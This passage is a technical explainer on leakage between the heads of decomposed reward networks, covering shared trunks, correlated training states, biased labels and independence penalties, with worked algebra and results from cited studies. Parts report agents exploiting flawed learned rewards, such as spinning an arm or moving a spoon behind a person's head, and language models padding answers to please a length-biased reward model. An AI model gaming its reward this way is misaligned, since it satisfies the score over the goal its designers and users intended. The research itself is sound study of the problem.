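The cross-update has head i's error as a factor, so it disappears when that error does. Suppose the trunk is large enough to represent every component, and each head has its own labels at all the relevant states. If monster updates shift the treasure head's output, the treasure labels correct the resulting error. Once every head fits its labels, the trunk receives no further updates. The temporary interference can slow training, but it leaves no leakage on the training states.

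*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) solves a small case exactly. An agent sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions, earning a reward of 1 if they match. The policy has one parameter for each context and a third, shared parameter that favours the first action in both. Raising the shared parameter helps in one context and hurts in the other. The gradients for the two contexts point along (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), so their cosine similarity is −½ whatever the parameters are. When the agent is trained with the correct action as a label, this interference never goes away, but training can settle only where both contexts are solved.

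When the agent learns only from the rewards of its own choices, however, training can stall near points where the agent has mastered one context but not the other. More than half of the starting points near zero performance lie in regions where one context improves while the other stalls or gets worse. In simulations, 20% of runs passed through a stretch where progress slowed to one part in 100,000 or less. With eight contexts, the later ones were mostly learned one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to leave than the one before.

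Schaul and colleagues studied parts of a policy's performance, so their numbers don't carry over to reward heads, but the mechanism might. An agent that has learned to avoid the monster by staying in a corner rarely finds the treasure, so its treasure head gets few labels to correct the effects of the monster updates.

Some cross-updates can persist even with a large trunk and separate labels. There are no labels to correct the resulting shifts at states outside the training set. If the labels are noisy, the errors never settle at zero, so each head's updates keep causing small random shifts in the other heads. A smaller step size reduces these shifts. The targets for value heads also depend on the policy and on the network's own estimates for the next state, so errors return whenever those change.

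### A trunk that is too narrow

Labels can't correct leakage if the trunk has no room for the difference between two concerns. Take a linear trunk that outputs a single number, and two concerns y1 and y2 with mean 0, variance 1 and a positive correlation ρ. Each head can only multiply the trunk's number by a weight, so the two outputs are multiples of one another. The choice that minimises the total squared error is for the trunk to carry the average of the two concerns and for both heads to output it. The monster head's error is then

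y1 − (y1 + y2)/2 = (y1 − y2)/2

which has variance (1 − ρ)/2. Each head therefore explains a share (1 + ρ)/2 of its own component's variance, which is 75% at a correlation of 0.5 and 95% at 0.9.

A monster head can explain 95% of the variance in the monster component and still be identical to the treasure head. In this example, the true components have a correlation of 0.9, while the heads' outputs have a correlation of 1. If only the treasure component rises by 1, the monster head's output rises by 0.5. When the true components are +1 and −1, both heads output 0. On states where the two concerns are unrelated, each head explains only half the variance of its component.

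More training doesn't remove lasting leakage. The two heads pull the trunk in opposite directions, so their updates cancel on average even though the errors remain. With temporary interference, the errors go to zero.

When the concerns differ in scale, the head for the smaller one is less accurate. Suppose the monster component has variance 4, the treasure component has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the trunk passes only one number to the heads, the best choice is mostly the monster component. The monster head then explains 98.5% of its component's variance, while the treasure head explains only 36%. The treasure head outputs about 0.28 times the monster component plus 0.08 times the treasure component, so it responds more than three times as strongly to a unit change in the monster component as to one in the treasure component. Rescaling the components to equal variance before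 training would remove this imbalance, but not the leakage.

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) shows that when linear regression tasks share a trunk with as many features as there are heads, no signal transfers between any two tasks. A trunk that is too small can make tasks interfere, according to the same paper. By this count, control networks have more than enough features. In the walking robot of Huang and colleagues, a layer of 256 units feeds six heads.

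Counting units can be misleading, however, because the trunk must also have the capacity to compute the features that the heads need. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, replaces the count with C, an upper limit on how much information the trunk's output Z can hold about the input. For K components the result is

I(Z, y1) + ... + I(Z, yK) ≤ C + TC

where TC, the total correlation, measures the dependence among the true components. With two components it is simply their mutual information. If two independent components each require 1 nat, the trunk needs a capacity of at least 2 nats. If they are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, they share 0.83 nats, and the minimum falls to 1.17. Six independent components would need at least 6 nats. Adding heads for unrelated concerns to a trunk of fixed capacity must therefore eventually cost some head part of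 its signal.

The bound concerns lost signal, and a head that has lost some of its own signal need not pick up another's. Khan's second quantity, residual coupling, is closer to leakage. It is the dependence that remains between the true components once the trunk's output is known. In the one-number trunk it is as large as it can be, because once the average of y1 and y2 is known, either one determines the other. Khan estimates residual coupling from the correlation between the tasks' errors on held-out data. For the one-number trunk the two heads' errors are (y1 − y2)/2 and (y2 − y1)/2, so their correlation is −1. The correlation between errors is therefore a simple check for reward heads whose true components are known, although errors can also correlate because the labels contain shared noise.

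Khan grouped tasks by similarity and gave each group its own small trainable add-on to a frozen network. This reduced the residual coupling substantially and did better than random groups of the same sizes. An older experiment, in *Flexible Multi-task Networks by Learning Parameter Allocation* (2019), directly varied how related two synthetic tasks were. The network had four parallel blocks and was kept small so that the tasks would compete. Either both tasks used all four blocks, or each task had two to itself. Sharing improved performance when the tasks were almost identical and hurt it when they were unrelated. The experiment measured only performance, so it shows that tasks compete for a small trunk but not what the heads contained.

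### When only the total has a label

As the Monster–Treasure splits showed, a loss on the total alone doesn't change when one head adds what another subtracts, and a wider trunk doesn't fix this. Gradient descent doesn't lead to the named split either. Both heads receive the same error δ, and the gradient for each head's weights is δφ(s), so every step changes w_1 and w_2 by the same amount and their difference keeps its random initial value. Each head therefore outputs half of the predicted total, plus or minus ½(w_1 − w_2)·φ(s), a remainder unrelated to the heads' names. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty in Atari games, where heads that read the same features were exchangeable.

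### Experiments with shared value networks

Most experiments on shared networks in control measure the agent's performance, which is only indirect evidence about leakage. The most detailed one on named reward components is by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022). *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* modifies soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, so that its value network has one head per reward component, plus one for the bonus the algorithm gives for varied actions. The paper compares this version with the ordinary single-value version on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each.

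A direct adaptation of the algorithm to decomposed rewards did significantly worse than the ordinary version. After two changes, the decomposed version slightly outperformed the ordinary one overall. One change was to how the algorithm combines its two copies of the value network. The other was conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which reweights the components' gradients at each step to maximize the gain of the component that gains least. Because the first change is unrelated to sharing between heads, the direct adaptation's poor result can't be attributed to the shared trunk alone.

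The clearest evidence comes from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where the decomposed version without CAGrad did worse than every other method. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to falls and other failures that end an episode. These failures are rare in Ant, and since no component can earn anything after one, each causes large errors in the component values. These errors are large values of δ_i in the cross-update formula, so they produce large updates to the shared layers. The ordinary algorithm may be less affected because its reward components partly cancel before training, with the penalty for effort offsetting the reward for moving forward. When the researchers removed these endings from the task, the gap between the two algorithms shrank considerably.

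CAGrad helped in Ant by giving less weight to the components with the largest errors, but it slowed training. On a walking task with obstacles, training ran at 26 steps per second with CAGrad, 142 with decomposition alone and 174 with the ordinary algorithm.

A second finding looks more like leakage. In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, the crash component is a penalty, so its true value can never be above zero. But once the agent had learned to land, the crash head's predictions drifted around zero and sometimes above it. This was most pronounced when the researchers cut the store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000. Signal from another head could produce this, but so could the crash head's own errors, because its training targets include its own predictions for the next state. Constraining the value to stay at or below zero made the predictions easier to interpret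 and left the agent's performance unchanged. Checking the sign of a head's predictions doesn't require knowing the true component values, so it is an easy first test for any head whose component has a fixed sign.

A head can also be wrong without leakage. In the same task, the landing head's predictions stayed flat after touchdown while the true value changed. The error remained when MacGlashan and colleagues trained new models to predict only the landing value, so that no other concern could interfere. The simulator gives the landing reward only after the craft has been still for some time, and the observations didn't include how long it had been still. Adding this time as an input raised the correlation between predicted and actual values over the last 25 steps from 0.521 to 0.996.

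Huang and colleagues also saw signs of interaction in their walking robot. With six heads and fixed weights, the rewards for steps and for gait fluctuated strongly during training, while those for height, torque and orientation were fairly stable. They took this to mean that the components influence one another. On three standard simulated tasks, the version with several heads still scored at least as well as the version with one:

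| Task | One head for the summed reward | One head per component |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3476.5 ± 98.0 | 3539.3 ± 23.9 |
| Walker2d | 2398.5 ± 1169.7 | 3162.0 ± 1263.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 12422.9 ± 620.4 | 12748.9 ± 501.8 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs, and the differences are small compared with the spread. More importantly, Huang and colleagues never trained separate value networks for comparison, so the shared layers may not have caused the fluctuations in the robot's rewards. The components also interact through the policy, since a change in balance alters the gait whatever the value network's structure.

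*Multi-Critic Actor Learning* (Mysore et al., 2022) compares a single shared value network with a separate value network for each task. Each task was a distinct style of behaviour, such as a fighting style in a video game. The paper reports gains of up to 56% from separate networks, and some styles were learned only with them. Because the baseline uses a single value function for all the styles, the gain combines the effect of separate outputs with that of separate trunks.

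In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (2023), the method did better with one output head per task than with a single head for all tasks. This was tested on three sets of small gridworld tasks, with 30 runs each, and the loss from using a single head was most visible in the set with seven tasks. Separate heads also beat a single head combined with PCGrad, a technique that removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient. A decomposed reward network already has separate heads, so only interference in the trunk is left.

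Recent work in control mostly keeps the shared trunk and changes other parts of the method. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains one value head per reward component with a plain sum of squared errors. The method intervenes only when the gradients of two components have a negative inner product, projecting the lower-priority gradient so that it no longer opposes the other. Khan proves that, in a linear Gaussian model with inputs rescaled to vary equally in all directions, the cosine between two tasks' gradients at the start of training has the same sign as the correlation between their labels. A narrow trunk merges concerns that are positively correlated, so their gradients will tend to agree, and a method that acts only on conflicts would not affect the merging.

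*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) studies agents trained in many environments in parallel, where one value network must fit different targets for the same state. Its remedy gives the value network, but not the policy, a label for the environment each sample came from. One version adds a separate linear head for each environment, and the other scales and shifts the shared features separately for each environment. Both keep the shared layers, so training on one environment can still change the value estimates for another. The remedy addresses the lack of separate outputs, which a reward network with labelled components already has.

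Sharing can also improve performance, as it did for the language-model reward heads in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, so performance alone doesn't show whether the heads leak. Schaul and colleagues suggest checking for interference by training a separate network for each component on the same fixed data. For reward heads, an engineer could measure excess dependence at intervals during training, then repeat the run with a wider trunk and again with separate networks, using the same states each time. Temporary interference should fade within a single run. Leakage from a narrow trunk should level off above zero and shrink when the trunk is widened. Any excess dependence that remains between separate networks can't come from the trunk.

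## Why do correlated training states cause leakage even between separate networks?

Two networks that share no layers can't disturb each other's outputs during training, but they can still leak because they learn from the same states. If two concerns nearly always occur together in those states, a head can predict its label almost as well from the other concern's variable as from its own. Ordinary features of training, such as a penalty on large weights, then push the head to use both variables.

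### A treasure with a guard

Suppose the monster in Monster–Treasure guards the treasure, so an agent near one is usually near the other. Let x1 measure how near the agent is to the monster and x2 how near it is to the treasure, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. This variant is a made-up example, and its numbers come from algebra rather than an experiment. The monster head is a separate network with two weights, w1 and w2. It outputs w1x1 + w2x2, and its label is exactly x1, so the correct weights are w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.

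Ridge regression fits such a head by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty α on the squared weights, a simple form of the weight decay common in neural network training:

E[(x1 − w1x1 − w2x2)²] + α(w1² + w2²)

At the minimum the derivatives with respect to both weights are zero, which gives two equations:

(1 + α)w1 + ρw2 = 1

ρw1 + (1 + α)w2 = ρ

Their solution is

w1 = (1 + α − ρ²) / ((1 + α)² − ρ²)

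w2 = αρ / ((1 + α)² − ρ²)

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 1.21 − 0.81 = 0.40. The head's weight is 0.29/0.40 = 0.725 on the monster and 0.09/0.40 = 0.225 on the treasure, although its training included no treasure labels.

The head's error, (1 − w1)x1 − w2x2, has a variance of 0.0149, or about 1.5% of the variance of the monster component, so the head would pass an accuracy check on the training states. If the agent finds a treasure without its guard, the monster signal x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. The correct output is then 0, but the head outputs 0.225.

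The penalty has this effect because it most strongly shrinks the components that vary least in the training states. We can write x1 as half the sum x1 + x2 plus half the difference x1 − x2. At a correlation of 0.9, the sum has a variance of 3.8 and the difference only 0.2. The penalty shrinks the sum's contribution by 5% and the difference's by 50%, which leaves 0.725x1 + 0.225x2. Only the difference distinguishes the monster from the treasure, so the penalty mostly removes the information that makes the head's name accurate.

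| Correlation in training states | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Error on training states | Error where x1 and x2 are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.885 | 0.052 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.522 | 0.431 | 0.6% | 41.4% |

The training error is lowest in the last row, where the head responds to the treasure almost as strongly as to the monster. If a second network fits the treasure component in the same way, it has the same weights with treasure and monster swapped. At a true correlation of 0.9, the two outputs then correlate at 0.97, an excess dependence of 0.61 nats.

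Correlation alone doesn't cause this leakage. Without a penalty (α = 0), the weight on x2 is zero at any correlation below 1, unless the labels are noisy and the data is limited. In that case, the fit puts some random weight on x2, typically 2.3 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0. Leakage is worse if the monster head can't observe the monster at all. At a correlation of 0.9, its best fit is then 0.9x2, which explains 81% of the variance of the monster component using only the treasure.

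### Experiments on correlated factors

Noise in the inputs has the same effect as the penalty. If each input is a true factor plus independent noise of variance α, ordinary least squares gives exactly the two weights above. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) works through this case for two factors with a correlation of 0.8, each with its own label. For each label, the fitted weights were 0.81 on its own factor and 0.14 on the other. The model explained 91.9% of the variance on correlated data and 87.6% on uncorrelated data. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its weights and percentages match a variance of 0.1.

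In the experiments, accuracy fell most when the correlation was strong and the noise was moderate. The formula for w2 suggests why. For a given ρ, the weight on the wrong variable peaks when the noise variance is α = √(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, w2 peaks at 0.31 when α is 0.44. The weight is smaller at lower noise because the head can rely on its own variable, and at much higher noise because it can rely on neither.

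Correlated training data caused the same problem with photographs. Funke and colleagues selected pictures of celebrities so that most of the men smiled and most of the women didn't, then trained a network to predict both attributes. It failed to recognise 49% of the rare non-smiling men. Making the network's two internal representations independent among pictures with the same attribute value cut this to 25%. Making them independent across all pictures backfires because the attributes themselves are correlated.

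The mixing is stronger without labels. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 variational autoencoders on images whose underlying factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, they had deliberately correlated. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called codes, and reconstructs the image from it. When the correlation was strong, one code typically followed the line along which the two factors rose together, and another followed the small deviations from that line. The two codes correspond to the sum and the difference in the ridge example.

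Träuble and colleagues scored how hard it was to tell two factors apart from the codes. On one set of images, the score for the correlated pair was 0.08 with no correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation got stronger. The median for the other pairs stayed at or below 0.09. The effect was smaller on two other image sets, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

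They also proved that a model of this kind, which assumes independent codes, can match correlated data perfectly only if its codes mix the true factors. Reward heads trained on their own labels are less free to mix factors than these codes, which are learned without labels. Heads trained only on the total reward are closer to the unlabelled case.

### The agent's policy chooses the training states

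In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour determines which states it visits and therefore how strongly two concerns correlate. An untrained agent that wanders around the guarded treasure meets the treasure and the monster together. Once it learns to wait until the monster patrols elsewhere, it is mostly near the treasure when the monster is far away, so the correlation falls and may turn negative.

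A monster head that learned its weights early, at a correlation of 0.9, starts with an error of 1.5%. If these weights stay fixed, the error rises to 12.6% when the correlation reaches zero and to 23.8% at −0.9. Continued training on the new states would replace the old weights, but not necessarily with correct ones. The weight on the treasure has the same sign as the correlation, so at −0.9 it settles at −0.225, and a nearby treasure then counts as evidence against a monster.

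This may also have affected the crash head in Lunar Lander, whose predictions drifted above zero after the agent had learned to land. A competent agent rarely crashes, so a store of only 20,000 recent steps would contain few crashes for the head to learn from.

*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe et al., 2023) attributes such spurious correlations to small amounts of training data or to data that cover too few combinations of features. Agents can encode these correlations and then fail when the correlations change. On continuous control tasks, adding a training objective that separates correlated features improved performance after such changes.

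A learned reward can also steer the agent towards states where the reward is wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with a single undivided reward in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated runs from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action and labelled pairs of runs according to the true reward. They trained a network to learn a reward from 52,326 such pairs, then trained a new agent on the learned reward. The table compares the new agent's success rate with that of an agent trained on the true reward.

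| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the agents had not simply failed to train. In the arm task, fast rotation had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training runs, so the learned reward put a small positive weight on it. The agent folded its arm and spun faster than in any training run, and at those speeds even a small weight produces a large reward.

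In the feeding task, most training runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them, and these two measures agree until the spoon passes the mouth. The agent therefore moved the spoon behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues measured how far the learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that is 0 for equivalent rewards and depends on the states chosen for the comparison. For a larger network, the distance was 0.210 on the states used to learn the reward and 0.707 on the states the agent went on to visit. For a smaller network, the distances were 0.233 and 0.598. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training states but further from it on the states the agent visited, so extra capacity, which helps when a trunk is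 too narrow, can make this problem worse.

Noisy preferences reversed the ranking in the same way. A reward learned from a simulated user who sometimes chose the worse run was closer to the true reward on the learning states than one learned from a consistent user (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the visited states (0.164 against 0.130). The one exception among the tasks was a simulated running task whose reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, where the rewards learned from the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the true one.

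These results are for a single reward output, so they show misplaced weights rather than leakage between named heads. In a decomposed network, the same error would be leakage whenever the misleading variable was one that another head was meant to handle.

### Leakage that is already in the labels

Better training states don't help if the labels mix the concerns. Human raters often let their view of one quality influence their score for another, which psychologists call the halo effect. Suppose two qualities are independent and equally variable, and a rater adds 0.3 times the other quality to each score. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.55. A head that fits its scores perfectly will put a weight of 0.3 on the wrong quality, even if it has its own network and whatever states it is trained on.

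*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) measured the halo effect directly. Crowdworkers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, workers judged a text on one criterion per task, and in the other they judged all five at once. A halo effect should make one worker's five scores for the same text closer together in the second condition.

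When workers saw all the criteria together instead of one at a time, the average variance across criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews (37%) and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles (28%), while the mean ratings barely changed. Part of the drop may be because these workers also used extreme scores less. The variance of their ratings across different texts fell too, but only by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, so general caution doesn't account for the whole drop. Ito and Kashima also note that workers may form an overall impression even when they rate one criterion at a time, in which case the comparison understates the halo effect.

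Rating the criteria separately is therefore one remedy, but it cost twice as much, at $0.02 for each of five ratings against $0.05 for all five together. Ito and Kashima also tried a statistical correction that estimates each worker's unobserved overall impression of each text along with the separate qualities. They tested it by using a few workers' simultaneous ratings to predict the average of 100 separate ones. With ten workers, the correction raised the correlation for the coherence of reviews from 0.078 to 0.393. It was less reliable for profiles, where the correlation for coherence with six workers fell from 0.674 to 0.493.

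Labels from language models can have the same fault. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that a language model's annotations shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when a sentence said that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business model, compared with a control sentence that named an unknown person. The backer's fame has no bearing on the quality being judged, but a head trained on these labels would learn to reward it.

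Preference data have the same problem. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) examined a dataset in which annotators compared people's personalities in pairs, and found biases, including a halo effect from physical attractiveness. Converting the pairwise choices into continuous scores may magnify these biases.

Sometimes the mixing is perceptual. People see a more saturated colour as brighter even when its actual brightness is the same. For this reason, annotators' ratings of the two properties were correlated in *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations* (2020). The leakage seemed to run only from saturation to brightness.

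A label can also be unreliable for one concern but sound for another. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026) studies a reward model that scores generated videos on five dimensions, including visual quality and agreement with the text prompt. For each dimension, the paper estimates how strongly each training video influenced that dimension's own head. A strong influence suggests a wrong label or a hard case. Examples with unusually strong influence on one dimension mostly had ordinary influence on the others.

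Among the 1% of videos with the most influence on the text-agreement head, 84.8% had the lowest possible label. On manual inspection, many of them matched most of their prompt. Correcting these labels and retraining raised the head's rank correlation with the test labels from 50.61 to 51.62 (out of 100). The other four heads' scores rose or fell by 0.18 to 0.32. Their labels had not changed, so these differences must come from the shared trunk or ordinary variation between training runs.

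Wang and colleagues also tried two automatic treatments. Removing videos with an extreme pull on any dimension raised the average correlation across the five heads from 68.26 to 69.57. Reducing the weight of each suspect label, while keeping the video's other labels, raised it to 69.38. Removing videos according to their combined pull on all dimensions lowered it to 67.80. On a separate benchmark, accuracy at picking the better of two videos rose from 64.27% to 70.16% with removal and 69.22% with reweighting. The experiments measured accuracy, not leakage between the heads.

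### Training states in which the concerns come apart

When the labels are correct, the direct remedy is to train on states in which one concern occurs without the other. A simulator can generate these states by placing the monster at random. In the guarded-treasure example, if a share p of the training states has random placement, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − p). Replacing 10% of the states with randomly placed ones reduces the monster head's weight on the treasure from 0.225 to 0.146. Replacing 20% reduces it to 0.104, and replacing half to 0.045.

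Constructed states can do the same with half as many replacements. Suppose the designer places the monster far away whenever the treasure is near, and near whenever the treasure is far, so that the two distances have a correlation of −0.9 in these states. Replacing 10% of the training states with these lowers the weight to 0.104. Replacing half lowers the overall correlation and the weight to zero.

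If new states are hard to collect, one can instead give more weight to the rare ones already collected. Suppose the monster and the treasure are each either near or far, and they match in 95% of 10,000 states. Each matching combination then has 4,750 examples and each mismatched one has 250, so all four count equally if each mismatched state gets 19 times the weight. This removes the correlation, but the estimates become about as noisy as they would be with 1,900 balanced states. Any wrong labels among the 500 mismatched states also count 19 times as much.

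More data from the same source doesn't have this effect. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of preference pairs from 780 to 52,326, success on the arm task rose only from 0.040 to 0.100 and on the scratching task from 0 to 0.013. The feeding task improved more, from 0.057 to 0.603, but remained far below the 0.990 achieved with the true reward.

Penalising the agent for leaving the training states made performance worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well. Removing irrelevant inputs worked better on the arm task, where performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading variable, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, was one the reward needed.

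Träuble and colleagues tested two remedies that rely on a little extra information. One used a few labels after training to convert the two mixed codes back into the original factors. With 100 labels, the score for how hard the factors were to tell apart fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell to 0.15. Unrelated pairs scored 0.07. This correction failed in some settings, for example when a factor was a category with no natural order.

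The other remedy trained the models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, without indicating which one. This often separated the factors perfectly, regardless of the correlation. The pairs preserved the correlation in the data, so the changes in a correlated factor were usually small. For reward heads, an equivalent pair would be two states that differ only in the treasure's position, together with the information that only one object has moved. Such pairs are easy to make in a simulator. None of these studies retrained named reward heads on rebalanced states or on such pairs, so it is unknown how much leakage either would remove in a control task.

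Some combinations can't be collected, and reweighting can't make up for having no examples. A walking robot, for instance, can't fall over and complete a step cleanly at the same moment. If only one of the four combinations of two concerns is missing, a linear head can infer it from the other three, but a more flexible network could output almost anything for it. Models may still extrapolate sensibly. One of Träuble and colleagues' models reconstructed images with combinations of size and viewing angle that had zero probability in its training data, although its codes still mixed the two factors.

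When the two concerns always move together, it is impossible to determine from the data which one each head should depend on. If the monster never leaves the treasure, x1 and x2 are identical in every training state, and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the labels perfectly. The ridge penalty then splits the weight equally, with 0.476 on each input, so the monster and treasure heads are the same function.

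## Do independence penalties remove the leakage?

An independence penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when two heads overlap. The overlap can be measured in their outputs, their weights, the inputs each one receives, or the policies an agent would follow if it maximised each head's reward separately. Published penalties usually reduce the overlap they measure, but this reduces leakage only if correct heads would not overlap in the same way. Heads for related concerns often should overlap.

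### Decorrelating a quality head from length

The clearest measurements come from language models. Raters often prefer longer answers, so a reward model learns to reward length, and a language model trained on its scores learns to pad its answers. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two heads on a shared trunk, one for quality and one for length, and discards the length head after training.

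Write r_Q and r_L for the two outputs, y⁺ and y⁻ for the preferred and rejected answers, and L(y) for the number of tokens in an answer. The ranking loss trains the sum of the heads to score the preferred answer higher:

−log σ(r_Q(y⁺) + r_L(y⁺) − r_Q(y⁻) − r_L(y⁻))

Here σ turns a score difference into a probability. This loss leaves the split between the heads open, so the method adds two penalties:

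length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|

The correlation ρ is computed over all the answers in a training batch, and w_Q and w_L are the weights of the quality and length heads. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head correlates perfectly with length and the quality head has no correlation with length. The full loss is the ranking loss, plus λ_L times the sum of the length losses on the preferred and rejected answers, plus λ_O times the orthogonality loss, with λ_L and λ_O both set to 1. The method normalises each head's weights because a quality head with all its weights at zero would otherwise satisfy both penalties.

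The table compares the quality head with an ordinary reward model on held-out preference pairs. Kendall's τ measures the rank correlation between score and length. The last two columns split accuracy by which answer the raters preferred.

| Training | Kendall's τ with length | Accuracy | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
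| Length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Length and orthogonality losses | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Using both penalties brought the ordinary correlation, which the loss targets directly, close to zero (−0.03) and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. But the quality head is still right far more often when the longer answer won. The gap between the last two columns narrowed only from 47.5 points to 37.

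A head can favour longer answers even when its score has near-zero correlation with length, because the correlation is computed across answers to different questions. Suppose an answer's length is q + d, where q is the typical length for its question and d is the answer's own deviation, and the two are independent with equal variance. A head that outputs d − q has zero correlation with length, yet among answers to the same question its score rises one for one with length. The ranking loss can't prevent this, because it compares answers to the same question, so the −q cancels.

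The remaining gap doesn't prove that the head leaks, either. In the test pairs, raters preferred the longer answer 66% of the time. Suppose this is because longer answers really are better on average, and the noise in raters' choices has the same variance as the difference in quality. If both are normally distributed, a head that reports true quality without error agrees with the raters in about 88% of pairs where they chose the longer answer and 58% where they chose the shorter one. This head has a gap of about 29 points without any leakage, because raters are more often wrong when they choose the shorter answer.

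Both explanations fit the numbers. One could tell them apart by padding an answer without adding content and checking whether the quality head's output rises, the equivalent of moving only the treasure. Language models trained on the quality head scored higher than the baselines at the same answer length, for average lengths of 210 tokens or more, and human raters agreed in a small study. These results show that the penalty was useful, but they don't show what the head contains.

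Batch size also limits the precision of a correlation penalty. With 128 independent answers, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so part of the length loss is always noise.

### Why orthogonal weights aren't enough

*ODIN* argues that orthogonal head weights separate the trunk's features for quality and length into orthogonal subspaces. But the trunk's activations along orthogonal directions can still be correlated.

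Suppose a trunk has two features, each with variance 1, that correlate at 0.9. The quality head uses only the first, with weights (1, 0), and the length head uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). The weights are orthogonal, so the orthogonality loss is zero, but the two outputs still correlate at 0.9.

In general, the covariance of the outputs is w_QᵀΣw_L, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Orthogonal weights make it zero when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or in special cases such as weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the example above. The penalty produces neither condition. Training could still reshape the trunk's features until they separate, but only through the loss on the outputs.

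The results are consistent with this. The length loss alone narrowed the accuracy gap by 9 points, and adding the orthogonality loss narrowed it by another 1.5. *ODIN* doesn't report a model trained with only the orthogonality loss, so it's unclear whether that loss has any effect on its own.

### When zero correlation is the wrong target

Length is a special case because the designers wanted the quality head to ignore it. In a decomposed reward network, both heads measure legitimate concerns, and the true components may be correlated. If they are, a penalty that forces the heads' outputs to be uncorrelated creates leakage.

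Suppose the true monster component x1 and the true treasure component x2 have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If the monster head is correct and outputs x1, the closest the treasure head can come to x2 without correlating with x1 is

x2 − 0.6·x1

The treasure head now depends on the monster component. If the monster component rises by 1 and the treasure component stays the same, the treasure head's output falls by 0.6. The head can explain at most 64% of the variance in the treasure component. Excess dependence is negative here, so the interconcept leakage score would be zero despite this fault.

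Training on the total doesn't help. If the heads also have to add up to the correct total, the symmetric solution is

monster head = 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2

treasure head = 1.5·x2 − 0.5·x1

The heads' outputs sum to exactly x1 + x2 and have zero correlation, so the penalty and the loss on the total are both at their minimum. But each head responds to the other concern with the wrong sign.

Funke and colleagues proved more generally that if two factors share information, and training forces their representations to share none, at least one representation must lose information about its own factor. Their linear example from the discussion of correlated training states shows the size of this loss. The last column of the table shows the result of a better penalty, which makes the representations independent only among examples with the same label.

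| | Labels only | Labels, plus independence | Labels, plus independence given the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, training correlation 0.8 | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| Variance explained, test correlation 0 | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |
| Weight on the head's own factor | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Weight on the other factor | 0.14 | −0.46 | 0 |

Enforcing full independence made the weight on the wrong factor more than three times as large and reversed its sign. It also worsened the fit, even on the correlated data used for fitting.

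### Independence given the labels

The better target allows two heads to be related to the extent that their true components are. In symbols, with z1 and z2 for the representations and s1 and s2 for the true factors, Funke and colleagues require

I(z1; z2 | s1) = 0 and I(z1; z2 | s2) = 0

The first condition means that among examples with the same value of s1, knowing z1 reveals nothing about z2.

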